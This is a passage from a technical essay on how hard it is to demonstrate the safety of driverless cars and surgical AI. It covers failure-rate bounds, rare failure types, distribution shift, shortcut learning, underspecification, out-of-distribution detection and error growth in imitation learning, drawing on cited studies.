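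These results are about extreme targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they never try. For some robots, the target is modest enough to test directly. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, cite a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. A maker could support that claim with about 30,000 attempts without a failure. When robotic surgery was only a proposal, Littlewood and Strigini thought that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients, because human surgeons fail fairly often. But an early trial includes far too few operations to show even moderate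 dependability.

Rare failures therefore escape affordable tests mainly where people demand very low rates of harm, as they do for fatal road crashes.

### Ten types of failure or a thousand

The bound does not distinguish between types of failure. But a developer who finds a failure will usually repair it, and how much that helps depends on how many other types there are. Suppose two cars both fail once every 10,000 miles. The first has ten types of failure, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, while the second has 1,000 types, each occurring once every 10 million miles.

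If a type occurs at a rate of λ per mile, its chance of not appearing in *m* miles is about e^(−λ*m*). After a million miles, each of the ten common types should have occurred about ten times, so the chance that a given one is still unseen is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. For each of the 1,000 rare types, λ*m* is 0.1, so the chance that it is still unseen is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5 percent.

| After one million miles | Ten types | 1,000 types |
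|---|---|---|
| Failures expected | 100 | 100 |
| Types expected to have appeared | Practically all 10 | About 95 |
| Failure rate if engineers repair every type seen | About 1 in 220 million miles | About 1 in 11,000 miles |
| Share of the risk removed | Over 99.99 percent | About 9.5 percent |

The two cars would have about the same number of failures in their test records, and both teams could truthfully report that they had fixed every problem they found. Yet one car would be almost free of failures, while the other would be nearly as dangerous as it was before the fixes.

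The records differ in one useful way. In the ten-type car the same failures keep coming back, while in the other car most failures are new. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and based on an idea of Alan Turing's, turns this difference into a number:

rate of failures of unseen types ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (miles driven)

A type with rate λ appears exactly once in *m* miles with probability λ*m* e^(−λ*m*). Dividing by *m* gives λ e^(−λ*m*), which is the type's rate times the probability that it is still unseen. Adding this up over all types shows that the expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by *m*, equals the expected total rate of the types not yet seen.

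For the car with 1,000 failure types, the formula predicts that about 90 types will have appeared exactly once. Dividing 90 by a million miles gives about one failure per 11,000 miles, which is the remaining rate in the table. For the car with ten types, the expected number seen once is 0.005, so the estimate is practically zero, as it should be. A team can therefore estimate the remaining risk from unidentified failures without knowing how many types there are or what they look like.

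The estimate depends on how engineers group failures into types. If they file a missed cyclist in rain and a missed cyclist at dusk together under "missed cyclist", fewer types will have been seen only once, and the estimate will fall although the car has not changed. Engineers also have to count failures before repairing them. If they fix each type as soon as it appears, it can't come back, so every type will have appeared exactly once and the estimate will be too high. For the ten-type car, the estimate would be one failure in 100,000 miles when the true remaining rate was close to zero.

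Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that driverless cars face a "heavy tail" of surprises. Unlike the imaginary cars, whose failure types were all equally rare, these cars would have a few common types that cause many of the early failures, and a very long list of rare ones that together still account for a substantial share of the risk. Test driving would bring quick progress while engineers fixed the common types. After that, the car would behave like the imaginary one with 1,000 types, and further repairs would hardly change the failure rate.

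In ordinary software, continued testing and repair can bring diminishing gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini tracked the testing of a command and control system, in which engineers repaired faults as failures revealed them. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. Between those two points, testing time grew almost twelvefold, while reliability improved less than fourfold. They explain that engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair improves reliability less. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

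Whether a particular driverless car has such a tail is an empirical question. Hand-written programs contain separate bugs, each with its own place in the code. A learned detector doesn't have separate bugs like these, and one round of retraining can improve it on many kinds of rare image at once, including kinds nobody has looked at. This could make repairs more valuable than in the example. But retraining could also make the detector worse on other images, a possibility the example leaves out.

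### What an update does to the evidence

Every calculation so far assumes that miles are independent and that the failure rate is constant. Real miles are only partly independent. A million passes through the same junction provide a lot of evidence about that junction but very little about one with a different layout, so a fleet's effective number of tests is lower than its mileage suggests. For the calculations to hold, the environment must also stay as it was during the tests. If a city adds a tram line, failure-free miles from before the change don't show how well the vehicles handle trams.

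The calculation also requires the software to stay the same, but developers of driverless cars update theirs regularly. A fleet might drive 200 million miles without a death, using 20 successive software versions for 10 million miles each. If each version counts as a new system, only the last 10 million miles are evidence about the latest one. The upper bound on its death rate is then 3 in 10 million miles, or 30 per 100 million, about 27 times the US rate for 2025. If all the miles count, the bound is 1.5 per 100 million.

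The larger total is legitimate if no update has made the car more dangerous. The clean record then bounds the average rate over all 20 versions, and the latest version can't be worse than that average. But it is hard to know that no update did harm. Littlewood and Strigini observe that most growth models assume that repairs work. They consider this assumption unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair could do. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

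For most car software this is probably too strict. If an update changes only the route planner, engineers can show that the braking code is identical, and earlier evidence about that code still counts to the extent that the car encounters similar situations. They can also replay recorded encounters through the new version and check where it does worse. The effects of retraining a network are harder to isolate, because retraining can change all the weights at once. A replay covers only recorded situations, so it gives little assurance about new failures in other situations.

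### Miles from large fleets

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, 1.3 million miles was a large total. Waymo has since reported more than 200 million miles without a human driver, well over the amount needed to compare its rates of common crashes with those of human drivers. That total is close to the mileage the RAND calculation requires for deaths, but still short of it. Even with no deaths in 200 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, somewhat above the US average. Another year or two of driving at that scale could close the gap, so the claim that a fleet would need centuries to drive enough miles no longer holds for the simplest version of the test.

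But these miles came after release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars were on the road. Data from a large fleet can establish whether the cars were safe enough on average, but passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the risk while the data is collected.

Rare types of failure can also exist despite a low average. Suppose one type of failure in a vehicle's software causes a death once in a billion miles. It would have an 82 percent chance of not appearing in 200 million miles. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's figures. If every vehicle had used that software, this type of failure would have killed about 3,300 people that year, equal to about 9 percent of the roughly 36,600 deaths on American roads in 2025.

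### Faster tests

Most test miles are uneventful, so testers learn little from them about rare crashes. Researchers call this the "curse of rarity". An obvious response is to skip these miles and concentrate on dangerous situations.

Importance sampling does this while still producing an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. The tester draws situations from a distribution *q* in which dangerous ones are common, and gives each failure a weight of *P*/*q*, where *P* is how often the situation occurs in real traffic and *q* is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the car crashes in 1 percent of those cases. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator makes half of all encounters sharp cut-ins, 20,000 are enough. Each crash then counts as 1/50,000 of a crash, which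 gives the correct estimate of one crash in 10 million encounters.

Choosing *q* is hard when a situation unfolds over many seconds and involves several cars. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues did this with dense reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, and theirs controlled the surrounding traffic. They removed uneventful moments from its training data so that it learned only from those that mattered for safety. The simulated drivers then behaved normally most of the time but made dangerous moves at selected moments, and the results were weighted to correct for this altered behavior. The researchers reported that the method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. That would reduce 275 million test miles to 275,000 at the lower end of the range and to under 3,000 at the upper end.

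All of this depends on *P*. If sharp cut-ins are three times as common on real roads as in the traffic model, the estimate of that risk will be three times too low, and running more simulations won't correct it. A situation the simulator cannot produce, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry, contributes nothing to the estimate or its margin of error. Importance sampling is therefore very good at measuring rare failures in modelled situations, but much weaker at finding failures in situations nobody has thought of. For this reason, He and colleagues (Feng is the corresponding author) warn that testing in simulation can underestimate the risk. They propose a roadmap, with open problems, in which researchers look for a provable upper limit on the failure rate and then lower it step by step.

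Computing power has changed this part of the argument considerably since 1993. Butler and Finelli considered a slow system, with one input a minute, that engineers could test 1,000 times faster than real time. For the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that needed to be found would still have taken between 19 and 66 years. A developer who spread 42 years of such testing over 10,000 processors today would finish in about a day and a half. Butler and Finelli also noted that checking whether an answer is correct can take longer than producing it, but a simulator can detect a collision automatically. Simulated testing of a driverless car is now limited more by the simulator's realism than by the number of hours required.

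Another way to reduce test mileage is to split a failure into a trigger and a response. Betschinske and colleagues describe how this works under ISO 21448. Suppose people step out in front of a car once every 1,000 miles, and the car is allowed to hit one of them at most once in 100 million miles. It must then fail in no more than one of 100,000 such encounters. Testers can measure how often people step out on ordinary drives, and test the response separately with about 370,000 encounters without a failure on a track or in simulation. (The number exceeds 300,000 because the two measurements share the 5 percent allowance for error.) The staged encounters must resemble real ones. Engineers must also know the trigger in advance, so this method can't reveal a failure with an unknown cause.

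Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test driving, including simulated fleets, tests on especially demanding routes and the use of redundant components. They found substantial shortcomings or missing steps in every one and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that the ratings were their own judgement, and the company Continental helped fund the work.

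### Counting evidence from before the test

The 3/*n* bound leaves out what engineers knew before the test. This seems wasteful, since a company that has studied its design for years has more reason for confidence than one that has not. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test, and update it with the results. But an optimistic prior can produce almost any answer, and few engineers could justify a full probability curve for the death rate of a new car.

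Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The engineers state only one thing, such as a 90 percent confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than some low rate *a*. Among all the priors that agree with this statement, the method then uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If *b* is the rate they want to stay below and θ is their initial confidence, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at *a* and the rest just above *b*. After *n* clean miles, their confidence that the rate is no higher than *b* is at least:

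θe^(−*an*) ÷ (θe^(−*an*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*bn*))

If *b* is the US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and *a* is a tenth of that, a team with an initial confidence of 90 percent needs about 75 million clean miles to reach 95 percent. Starting at 50 percent, it needs about 297 million, and at 10 percent, about 519 million. The ordinary calculation requires 272 million miles, so a team whose 90 percent confidence is well-founded could save nearly three-quarters of them. A team starting at 50 percent would need slightly more than 272 million, partly because the Bayesian result is a stronger claim, giving the probability that the car is good enough, which the ordinary bound does not provide.

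The method can also carry evidence across software updates. The old version's record can support the initial confidence in the new one, with a deduction for the chance that the update did harm. Someone still has to justify both the initial confidence and the deduction. At an initial confidence of 95 percent, the car would need no test miles at all, so a slight overestimate can eliminate a great deal of test driving. Engineers usually base such confidence on experience with similar designs, but Littlewood and Strigini noted that developers often use software to build radically new systems, for which earlier designs are a poor guide.

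## Test data do not match the conditions of use

A bound such as 3/*n* holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Accuracy on held-out data has the same limit, because the held-out images usually come from the same streets, cameras and seasons as the training images. A network can do well on them and still do badly in a city or hospital that supplied no images.

### What held-out accuracy estimates

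Let *P* be the distribution of the test images, meaning how often each kind of image occurs among them, and let *Q* be the distribution that the machine meets in use. Suppose a network *h* receives an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and the loss *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The network then has two expected errors, where E means the average over very many draws:

error on the test distribution: *R*(*P*) = E[*L*(*h*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*

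error in use: *R*(*Q*) = E[*L*(*h*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *Q*

Testers count the wrong answers on *m* test images and divide by *m*. As *m* grows, the result approaches *R*(*P*). Testers can use it to estimate *R*(*Q*) only if they have some reason to think that *P* and *Q* are alike.

Each error is also a sum over groups of images, with each group's share multiplied by its error rate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test set are pushing bicycles, and that a detector misses all ten but finds everyone else. Its test error is

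0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001

so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. If 3 percent of the pedestrians it meets in use are pushing bicycles, its error there is 3 percent, thirty times as high, although the network is the same. A test set ten times larger with the same mix would only confirm the 99.9 percent more precisely.

Testers who know about the group can measure its error separately and reweight the total to match the streets where the car will drive. They can't do this for a group with no test images. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a group can be missing even when *P* and *Q* are identical, because a sample may contain nothing from the distribution's rare regions. The network's behavior in those regions depends on assumptions built into its design, since no data constrained it there.

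Distribution shift, shortcut learning and underspecification can each make the error in use higher than the test error, and they call for different remedies.

### Distribution shift on the road

Much driving research uses nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. As *CityGen* (2026) notes, the standard procedure is to train and test models on both cities, so a good score doesn't show how well a model would perform in a new city.

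In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive on the Boston drives alone and ran it on drives from three districts of Singapore. They also ran UniAD, trained in the usual way, on camera images with artificial weather added at the highest of five strengths. Both models are "end-to-end", which means developers train perception and planning together, from sensor data to a planned path.

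| Model and conditions | Average error of planned path (metres) | Collision rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SparseDrive, Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| SparseDrive, One-North | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| SparseDrive, Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51 |
| UniAD, original images | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| UniAD, changed brightness | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| UniAD, fog | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| UniAD, snow | 1.18 | 0.97 |

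The Singapore collision rates are 10 to 51 times the Boston rate, but the Boston rate is so low that a few more or fewer collisions could change the ratio a lot. The Singapore districts may also be harder to drive in for any model, including one trained there. The weather results are better evidence that the shift itself increased collisions, because the scenes stayed the same and only the images changed. Fog barely affected UniAD's collision rate, while snow more than tripled it, so testing only in fog would have given a team little warning about snow.

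In these open-loop tests, a "collision" was a planned path that ran into something in the recording, and no car followed the path. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) ran closed-loop tests on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same road and traffic, but one contained a situation from the standard simulator and the other a changed version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the changed routes. The researchers also extended a rule-based driver, which had access to the simulator's own data, to handle the new situations. It completed 95.3 percent of the changed routes, so the routes were solvable.

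Among the four strongest models, a score combining driving quality and success fell by 7.2 percent when what the car had to brake for looked different, but by 53.6 percent when the car had to do something rarely shown in training, such as wait behind people walking in the road. One model, SimLingo, hit the pedestrians in 87 percent of those runs. Simulated streets differ from real ones, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator.

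The National Academies describe a learned drone-racing controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outflew it.

Some systems handle such shifts much better. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested motion planners on unfamiliar datasets and under random disturbances that push the car off its usual course. A planner called CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning, lost at most 8 percent of its performance even under strong disturbances. Rule-based planners made less progress along their routes but had the fewest collisions. The effect of a shift therefore has to be measured for each system.

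### Shortcut learning

A network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn them around lesions they already suspected, so the marks often appeared with cancer. This is shortcut learning, in which a model uses a cue that merely correlates with the correct answer in its data. The shortcut raises the score on held-out images from the same clinics, which have the same marks, but it fails on patients whom no doctor has examined yet, because their lesions are unmarked.

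Gerstenecker and colleagues removed one object at a time from driving scenes to find the shortcuts that models relied on. A planner called PlanT 2.0 steered around standard roadworks perfectly, but its score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in the lane, although the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. Neither seems to have learned the more useful rule of not driving into an occupied space. The four strongest models also all drove into a wall across the road, which in most runs carried a full-size photograph of a street. TransFuser++ had a laser scanner that could have measured the wall.

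Removing objects is a good test because it separates the cue from what matters, though the tester has to suspect the cue first. Cones are an obvious candidate, but a model could also depend on a texture or a pattern of laser reflections that no person would notice.

### Underspecification

Two networks with the same design, training data and test accuracy may have different weaknesses, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. Developers then cannot use the test to choose between these models, so which one they get depends on chance.

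Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference, not β or *D* separately. The rate is 0.25 a day both when β = 0.5 and *D* = 4 and when β = 0.3 and *D* = 20, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But in the model, infections peak at about 15 percent of the population infected at once in the first case and about 53 percent in the second.

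A neural network has millions of such parameters, so D'Amour and colleagues studied the problem by experiment. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. They then tested the copies on ordinary held-out images and ran "stress tests" on altered images. On ordinary images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's rank on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on pixelated ones.

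They repeated the experiment with ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies performed similarly on photographs from the four types of camera used in training, but their performance varied more on photographs from a fifth type that was absent from the training data. The test on the fifth type used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the main test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the greater variation.

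Pixelation lowered the accuracy of all the copies by much more than the copies differed from one another. Their average accuracy on the pixelated images was 19.7 percent, so even the best seed gave a poor classifier. Underspecification matters more after retraining, when the earlier stress tests are still needed even if held-out accuracy is unchanged.

### Other hospitals, other instruments and smoke

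Cameras, surgical instruments and surgeons' habits can differ between hospitals. *CPKD* (2025) presents a network that identifies which phase doctors have reached when removing tissue from the lining of the gut. The network did worse on 95 videos from two outside centres than on its internal test set. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in tools and in the doctors' levels of experience.

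*RobustSurg* (2025) studied software that outlines objects in images from gallbladder surgery. On images from a centre not included in the training data, several methods struggled to tell a grasper, which holds tissue, from a hook, which cuts it with electric current, because the instruments came from different manufacturers. The labels did not control any equipment in the systems tested, but a robot that relied on them could misjudge which instrument was about to cut.

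A change of surgical technique can affect a model's performance as much as a change of hospital. *CataractSAM-2* (2026) cites work by Mueller and colleagues in which models trained on standard cataract operations "retain approximately 85–89% phase-recognition accuracy" on a small-incision technique. This could mean that the models were 85 to 89 percent accurate, or that they lost 11 to 15 percent of their original accuracy. Either way, at least 11 percent of the phase labels were wrong. The CataractSAM-2 model accurately outlined the iris and instruments in glaucoma surgery without being adapted for it, but this evidence consists of three example scenes.

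Conditions also change within a single operation. Electric cutting tools produce smoke, which hides edges and washes out colours. *SurgiATM* (2025) used software to clean smoky images before passing them to MedSAM, a large pretrained model that outlines objects in medical images. This moderately improved how well MedSAM found the instruments. The improvement shows that smoke had reduced accuracy and that engineers can recover some of the loss once they know the cause.

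### Collecting wider data

If the training data miss a city, the obvious answer is to collect data there. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) compared training sets by how "surprising" a model found recorded traffic in Miami and Austin. A model trained on 63,000 geographically mixed scenarios had a surprise score of 0.228, while one trained on 200,000 scenarios from a single source had a worse score of 0.264. These scores do not measure driving performance, but the comparison suggests that variety can help more than volume. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured driving scores directly. Its method estimates which kinds of data would improve a planner most and adds those first, and it outperformed other selection methods with up to 80 percent less data.

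Adding more data of the same kind brings diminishing gains. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that earlier work found roughly log-linear gains for end-to-end driving, meaning that each tenfold increase in data adds about the same improvement. Repeating the gain from increasing one million examples to ten million would therefore take about 90 million more. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the benefit differs between lane-keeping, lane-changing and turning, so an average can hide a manoeuvre that hardly improves.

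Better training can also make a model less sensitive to a change of location. *RoCA* (2025) reports that a model trained with its method on data from Boston, and none from Singapore, had less than half the baseline's collision rate in Singapore. A model can be adapted to the new place as well. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted driving policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without recordings of local drivers to copy, and the adapted policies did substantially better than the originals.

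Fang and colleagues let models adjust a small fraction of their parameters while running. Across six models, this undid an average of 30 percent of the increase in collision rate caused by heavy image noise. The other 70 percent remained, which is a reason for caution. Each adjustment is also a small software update, so the maker would have to validate the adjustment procedure too.

### Restricting the conditions

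A maker can also limit how a system is used so that *Q* resembles *P*. A car that is driven only in Boston needs no evidence about Singapore, and a hospital can limit a surgical tool to the cameras and instruments used in its tests. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers test medical models for the particular clinics and patients they will serve. Limiting use is probably the most dependable of the remedies, because the maker can rely on measured performance instead of predicting performance in unfamiliar conditions.

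Restricting the operating domain works for conditions that someone can name and recognise in time. For example, a maker can exclude snow and check the forecast. But a domain that includes rain can also include flooded roads, which have already led to one recall of driverless cars. Many of the changed routes in *Fail2Drive* would also fall inside an ordinary operating domain, since the road and traffic stayed the same and only an object was new. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats monitoring during operation as critical in open environments, where a system must detect when conditions differ from those its makers anticipated.

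### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on a large, varied set of images can make a classifier more accurate on altered images, but it may not remove the differences between copies of the same model. D'Amour and colleagues tested BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on about 300 million images. It scored 55.5 percent on the pixelated images, against 19.7 percent for ResNet-50. But the accuracy of its 30 copies still varied far more on some altered images than on ordinary ones. On low-contrast images, for instance, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.09 on the ordinary test.

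The driving results are mixed. SimLingo builds on a pretrained vision-language model, but its success rate in *Fail2Drive* fell from 79.3 to 55.0 percent, one of the largest drops. Orion, which also contains a large language model, had the smallest relative drop of the seven, but its success rate started at only 52.0 percent.

*Surg-R1* (2026) compared a specialised surgical model with general-purpose ones on data from several hospitals. It reports that at one hospital, the general models "severely degrade" on unfamiliar tissue and lighting when asked which instrument was doing what to which tissue. They tended to answer with combinations that are common in surgery, whatever the image showed. Some of the general models tested, such as GPT-5.1, have since been replaced by newer ones, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The researchers also built the specialised model themselves.

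### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car whose network can't handle an unfamiliar image might still be safe if the system recognised the image as unfamiliar and slowed the car down. Researchers call this recognition out-of-distribution detection. It covers anything from a change in lighting to an object that never appeared in training. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that safety authorities, including the European aviation regulator EASA, see a need for it.

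The network's confidence can be a useful signal near its training data, but Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why it can fail far from them. A classifier divides the space of possible images with a boundary and is typically least confident close to it. In a region with no training images, no data determined where the boundary should run. An image there can therefore lie far from the boundary and get a confident answer without evidence to support it.

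Disagreement between separately trained copies of a model is a better signal, and it rises when images are unfamiliar. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of images from ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual positions and settings. But disagreement still misses many errors. A typical pair agreed on 49 percent of the ObjectNet images, but each copy was right on only about 26 percent, so the pair gave the same wrong answer on at least about 23 percent.

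Whatever the signal, a detector computes a score *s*(*x*) for each input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold *t*. It can go wrong in two ways:

false alarm rate = probability that *s*(*x*) > *t* when *x* is familiar

miss rate = probability that *s*(*x*) ≤ *t* when *x* is unfamiliar

Engineers can measure the false alarm rate on ordinary held-out data, and it has to be very low. At ten images a second, a rate of 1 percent would mean 360 false alarms an hour if each image could trigger one. Raising the alarm threshold or requiring several suspicious images in a row reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

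To measure how often the detector misses unfamiliar inputs, engineers need a sample of the ones the car will meet. Nobody has such a sample, and a team that did could add it to the training data. Teams therefore test with substitutes, such as snow, escaped animals and overturned lorries. If the detector catches 99 percent of these, that figure is another accuracy on held-out data. It applies to inputs like those the team thought of, and doesn't give the miss rate for others, such as a wall with a picture of a street on it.

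*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Developers usually set a detector's parameters using images they have chosen to count as unfamiliar, and the result varies with their choice. The proposed method uses only the original training data and performs comparably on standard benchmarks. Tuning no longer depends on the developers' choice of images, but the benchmarks still consist of unfamiliar images that someone selected.

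Testers can make the evaluation more demanding by withholding whole categories from training. They could train a detector on data without animals, test it on animals, then repeat this with fallen cargo and other categories. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) explains that the separation must be strict because a category included in training is no longer unfamiliar to the detector, so the test loses its value. If a detector catches every withheld category, engineers have some reason to expect it to catch a new one. That reason is stronger the more the new category resembles those they were able to withhold.

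## Components that pass their own tests can form an unsafe system

The shifts described so far, such as a new city, smoke in the abdomen or an animal on the road, came from outside the machine. A machine can also cause a shift itself, because its movements determine what its sensors record next. If a car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its sensors record the road from an angle that few human drivers in its training data ever had. This can happen on the same street, even if the network passed every test on recorded drives.

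### How small errors grow

Many driving and surgical policies learn by behavior cloning, in which developers record an expert and train a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how far a low error on recordings can understate the errors a policy makes once it is in control.

Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations the expert encountered. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let *J* be the expected total cost. Then

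*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

If a mistake had no effect on later inputs, the extra cost would be at most *T*ε. The additional factor of *T* comes from what happens after the first mistake. The policy is then in a situation that the recordings may not contain, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. If the chance of a first mistake is ε at each step, the expected cost is at most

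ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

which grows with the square of *T*. If all the errors fall on the first step, the cost can reach the full *T*²ε.

Suppose a policy matches the expert 99.99 percent of the time (ε = 0.0001) on a task of 100 steps, which takes ten seconds at ten decisions a second. Without feedback, the policy would make 0.01 mistakes per run on average. With feedback, the upper bound on that average is 100² × 0.0001 = 1, which is a hundred times higher.

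At most about one run in 100 contains any mistake, but that run can go wrong for most of its length. A crash can happen only once per run, so the bound on crashes is *T*ε, or 1 percent of runs. An hour of driving contains 360 ten-second runs, so a policy with 99.99 percent accuracy could still crash up to 3.6 times an hour.

A real policy usually recovers from a small mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) replaces one factor of *T* with *u*, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to get back on course, *u* is about 5 and the extra cost is 5 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.05. But ε is now the policy's error in situations it gets itself into, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert. The paper's training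 method, DAgger, lets the policy act, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data.

Researchers disagree about how often the worst case arises. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with a suitable training objective, longer tasks need not require more recordings. Their proof assumes that the total penalty has a fixed limit and that some policy the network could learn behaves exactly like the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot, the imitator did no worse relative to the expert as the task got longer.

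Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much less favourable result for actions such as steering. Guarantees that rely on a network matching an action exactly, as it can with a chess move, don't carry over to steering angles, which it can only approximate. They proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances when left alone. For example, a one-millimetre error that grows by 10 percent a step reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100.

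Their proof uses specially constructed systems and applies to policies that respond smoothly to their inputs, so it doesn't show that any particular car has this problem. They also found ways to avoid it, such as carrying out several planned actions before planning again, or training on more varied demonstrations. In theory, growth can therefore range from none to exponential, so developers have to measure it.

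### Open-loop and closed-loop results

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues found that two driving networks with the same error on recordings could drive very differently in a simulator. Error on recordings correlated much more closely with driving performance when they chose the recordings and the error measure more carefully. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Haq and colleagues found that large errors in open-loop tests always led to serious safety violations in closed loop, but that open-loop tests missed many of the violations that closed-loop tests found.

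Open-loop tests have improved since then. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. For seven planners, the distance between the planned path and a human's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score. A negative correlation is expected, since smaller errors should mean better driving, but with seven planners it could easily be due to chance.

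NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether a four-second plan would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Its scores correlated at 0.90 with closed-loop scores across eight planners. One exception, SafeDrive, had the best collision score but ranked fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, so the lower ranking doesn't mean SafeDrive was more dangerous than its NAVSIM score suggested.

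A test can rank models correctly but provide little evidence about whether any of them is good enough. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models could make an ordinary turn at a junction in three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct streets from real recordings.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed in AlpaSim (%) | Odyssey (%) | HUGSIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
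| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

In NAVSIM, 86 to 95 percent of these four models' plans for turns succeeded, under a stricter rule than the one used in the closed-loop tests. Garage, the model with the lowest NAVSIM score, passed the most turns in two of the three simulators.

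Gao and colleagues also measured the feedback directly. Inside junctions, garage's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2 to 3 percent of frames when they placed it at positions from the human drive, and on 12 percent when it drove on from positions it had reached by itself.

They then rotated the car by four degrees as it entered the junction. This made three models fail between 18 and 32 percent of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the car was rotated to one side, and that side differed between models. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. In the opposite experiment, they rotated the plans from 71 failed turns to cancel the car's heading error. This corrected 36 of the turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction corrected three.

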